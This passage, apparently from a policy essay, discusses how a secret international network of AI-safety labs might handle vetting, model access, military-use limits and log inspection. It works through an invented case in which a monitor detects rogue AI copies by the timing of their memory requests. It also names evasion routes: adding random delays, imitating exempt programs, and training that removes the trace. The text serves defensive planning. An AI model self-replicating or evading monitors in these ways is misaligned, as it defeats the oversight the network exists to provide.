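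Members could weaken this power by accepting one another's clearances. If Germany cleared a researcher, a lab in Canada could hire her, and if the Canadian government objected, it would have to explain why to a joint panel. But each member would then depend on the others' vetting, as the Americans depended on British vetting when they let Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, into Los Alamos.

The vetting would make hiring even harder. Belfield notes that it can include questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug use, and that staff may need permission to attend a conference abroad. Many would work in cramped rooms without windows, phones or familiar software such as Slack. He expects these restrictions to slow research too.

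In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged researchers at those companies to quit. The network would need people with their experience, but someone who has just left a company on principle may not want a job that forbids speaking in public.

### Access to the models

A lab that studies how to stop frontier models would need copies of them on its own computers. If it used them over the internet, as ordinary customers do, every test of a secret method would send that method to the company's servers. Companies guard the model files closely, and governments can also intervene, as the United States did twice in 2026.

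The network would be less dependent if it trained its own models, but few governments could afford that. Belfield calculated in 2024 that, if trends continued, a single frontier training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. The computers would cost about ten times as much. By comparison, Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, Bengio's existing lab, up to C$300 million.

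The network could instead sign contracts with the companies. A company would give the labs a copy of each new model, and its government would promise in advance not to take the copy back. In return, the company would learn how its model might escape. The US government would probably insist on testing American models first. The contract could give its agencies 30 days to do so, after which the other labs would get the model automatically.

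The 30 days should start when the company begins using a model internally rather than when it puts the model on sale. Labs that received only released models could not have studied some of the models behind the 2026 break-ins.

### Checking a ban on military use

CERN can enforce its ban on military work fairly easily because anyone can read its results. INTELSAT had less need to worry about military use because armed forces set up their own satellite systems. A secret AI network would publish little, and if it succeeded, its AIs might be better than anything the members' armed forces had.

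Bengio's ban on seeking military or economic dominance is also hard to apply to particular cases. Protecting a navy's computers from a rogue AI makes the navy stronger, even though it does not look like an attempt at dominance. A rule about actions would be easier to enforce than one about aims. For example, members could run the defenses on any computer they owned or had permission to protect, but would need the other members' approval before breaking into anyone else's.

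Each lab could log every run of a model with hacking skills and store copies of the log with the other members so that nobody could secretly edit it. Inspectors from other member countries could compare the log with the lab's computing capacity. A lab with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If its log accounts for 228,000, the inspectors can ask what happened to the other 5 percent. Some chips will have been broken or idle, so a gap alone would not prove cheating.

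This would help inspectors find a forbidden project inside a lab, but not catch an intelligence officer who learned a technique there and had colleagues rebuild it elsewhere. Officers would have many chances to do this, because the labs would have to work closely with security agencies to put the defenses in place. The labs could reduce the risk by giving agencies finished software without explaining how it works, although a skilled team can often work that out by taking the software apart.

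A good board would offer only limited protection. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that LawZero has a board to help it decide whom to work with and how to share its research, so that its work does not become "a tool of domination". A board can turn down a partner it distrusts, but it cannot see what an intelligence agency does with software the agency already has.

Countries outside the network would know even less. AI has no equivalent of the nuclear information barrier, so outsiders would have to trust the members to police each other.

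### How the network would handle one secret

An invented case shows how these rules might work together. Suppose a Canadian lab discovers that when AI models from a popular family copy themselves to a new computer, they leave a faint trace in the timing of their first memory requests. In tests, a monitor that looks for this trace finds 90 percent of the copies. If the lab published the method, it would stop working, because a rogue AI could read about it and add random delays to its requests. The lab also used a secret British technique to discover the trace.

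| When | Who is told | What they learn | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | The network's duty officer | Everything | The lab's director |
| Within three days | A second lab, in another country | Everything | The duty officer |
| Within a week | All member governments | That the method exists, what it finds and how reliable it is | Nobody, because the rules require it |
| After testing | Security agencies and cloud companies | How to run the monitor, but not how it works | A disclosure panel |
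| At the same time | The company that made the model | That its model can copy itself | The panel |
| After a confirmed detection | The country where the copy is running, even if it is not a member | Which computer to check | The panel |
| On a date set in advance | The public | What happened and, once it is safe, the method | The panel |

The duty officer would work for Bengio's umbrella organization, and the director would have to call the officer on the first day so that the Canadian government could not keep the discovery to itself. Until the second lab had checked the result, the researchers would keep their notes off any computer that the lab's own AI systems could read.

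The second lab would measure false alarms as well as successes. Suppose the members scan 10 million computers, and the monitor finds 45 of the 50 that contain copies of the rogue AI. If it also wrongly flags one healthy computer in a thousand, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 220 is real. Investigators could still use it to decide where to look, but it should not shut down computers automatically.

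The panel would not tell the model's developer about the trace. If the developer used the monitor to check whether new versions still copied themselves, it might accidentally train them to copy themselves without leaving the trace.

Deciding what to tell China would be harder. A copy running in Shanghai threatens everyone, so Chinese officials should know which computer to check. But if they received hundreds of these warnings, their experts could compare the computers and perhaps work out what the monitor was looking for. The panel might accept that risk during a major outbreak but not for a single copy doing no damage.

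The public should hear about the incident long before it learns the method. Bengio has joined 400 scientists in an open letter that calls for an international AI regulator and asks for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The network could announce that a model had copied itself, name the company that made it and explain how to protect a computer, without mentioning memory requests.

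Each member government could appoint one person to the panel, alongside a few independent scientists, and most decisions could require two thirds of the votes. Hosting the lab would not give Canada a veto, but originator control would give Britain one because the method depends on a British secret. The members could adapt NATO's silence rule and give Britain 48 hours to object to each new recipient. Britain might not accept that for its most sensitive secrets, in which case the lab would be wise not to build on them.

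All of this assumes there is time. If the monitor found a rogue AI spreading on the first day, the duty officer would have to send the finding to the agencies and cloud companies at once and let the panel review the decision afterwards.

The worst dispute would arise if the monitor found a program that belonged to a member's own intelligence agency. That member would want the panel to suppress the detection method or exempt the program, but it might be unwilling to say why. The rules could bar it from voting only if the others knew the program was its own. If the panel granted an exemption, other members would ask for exemptions too, and a rogue AI could escape detection by imitating an exempt program.
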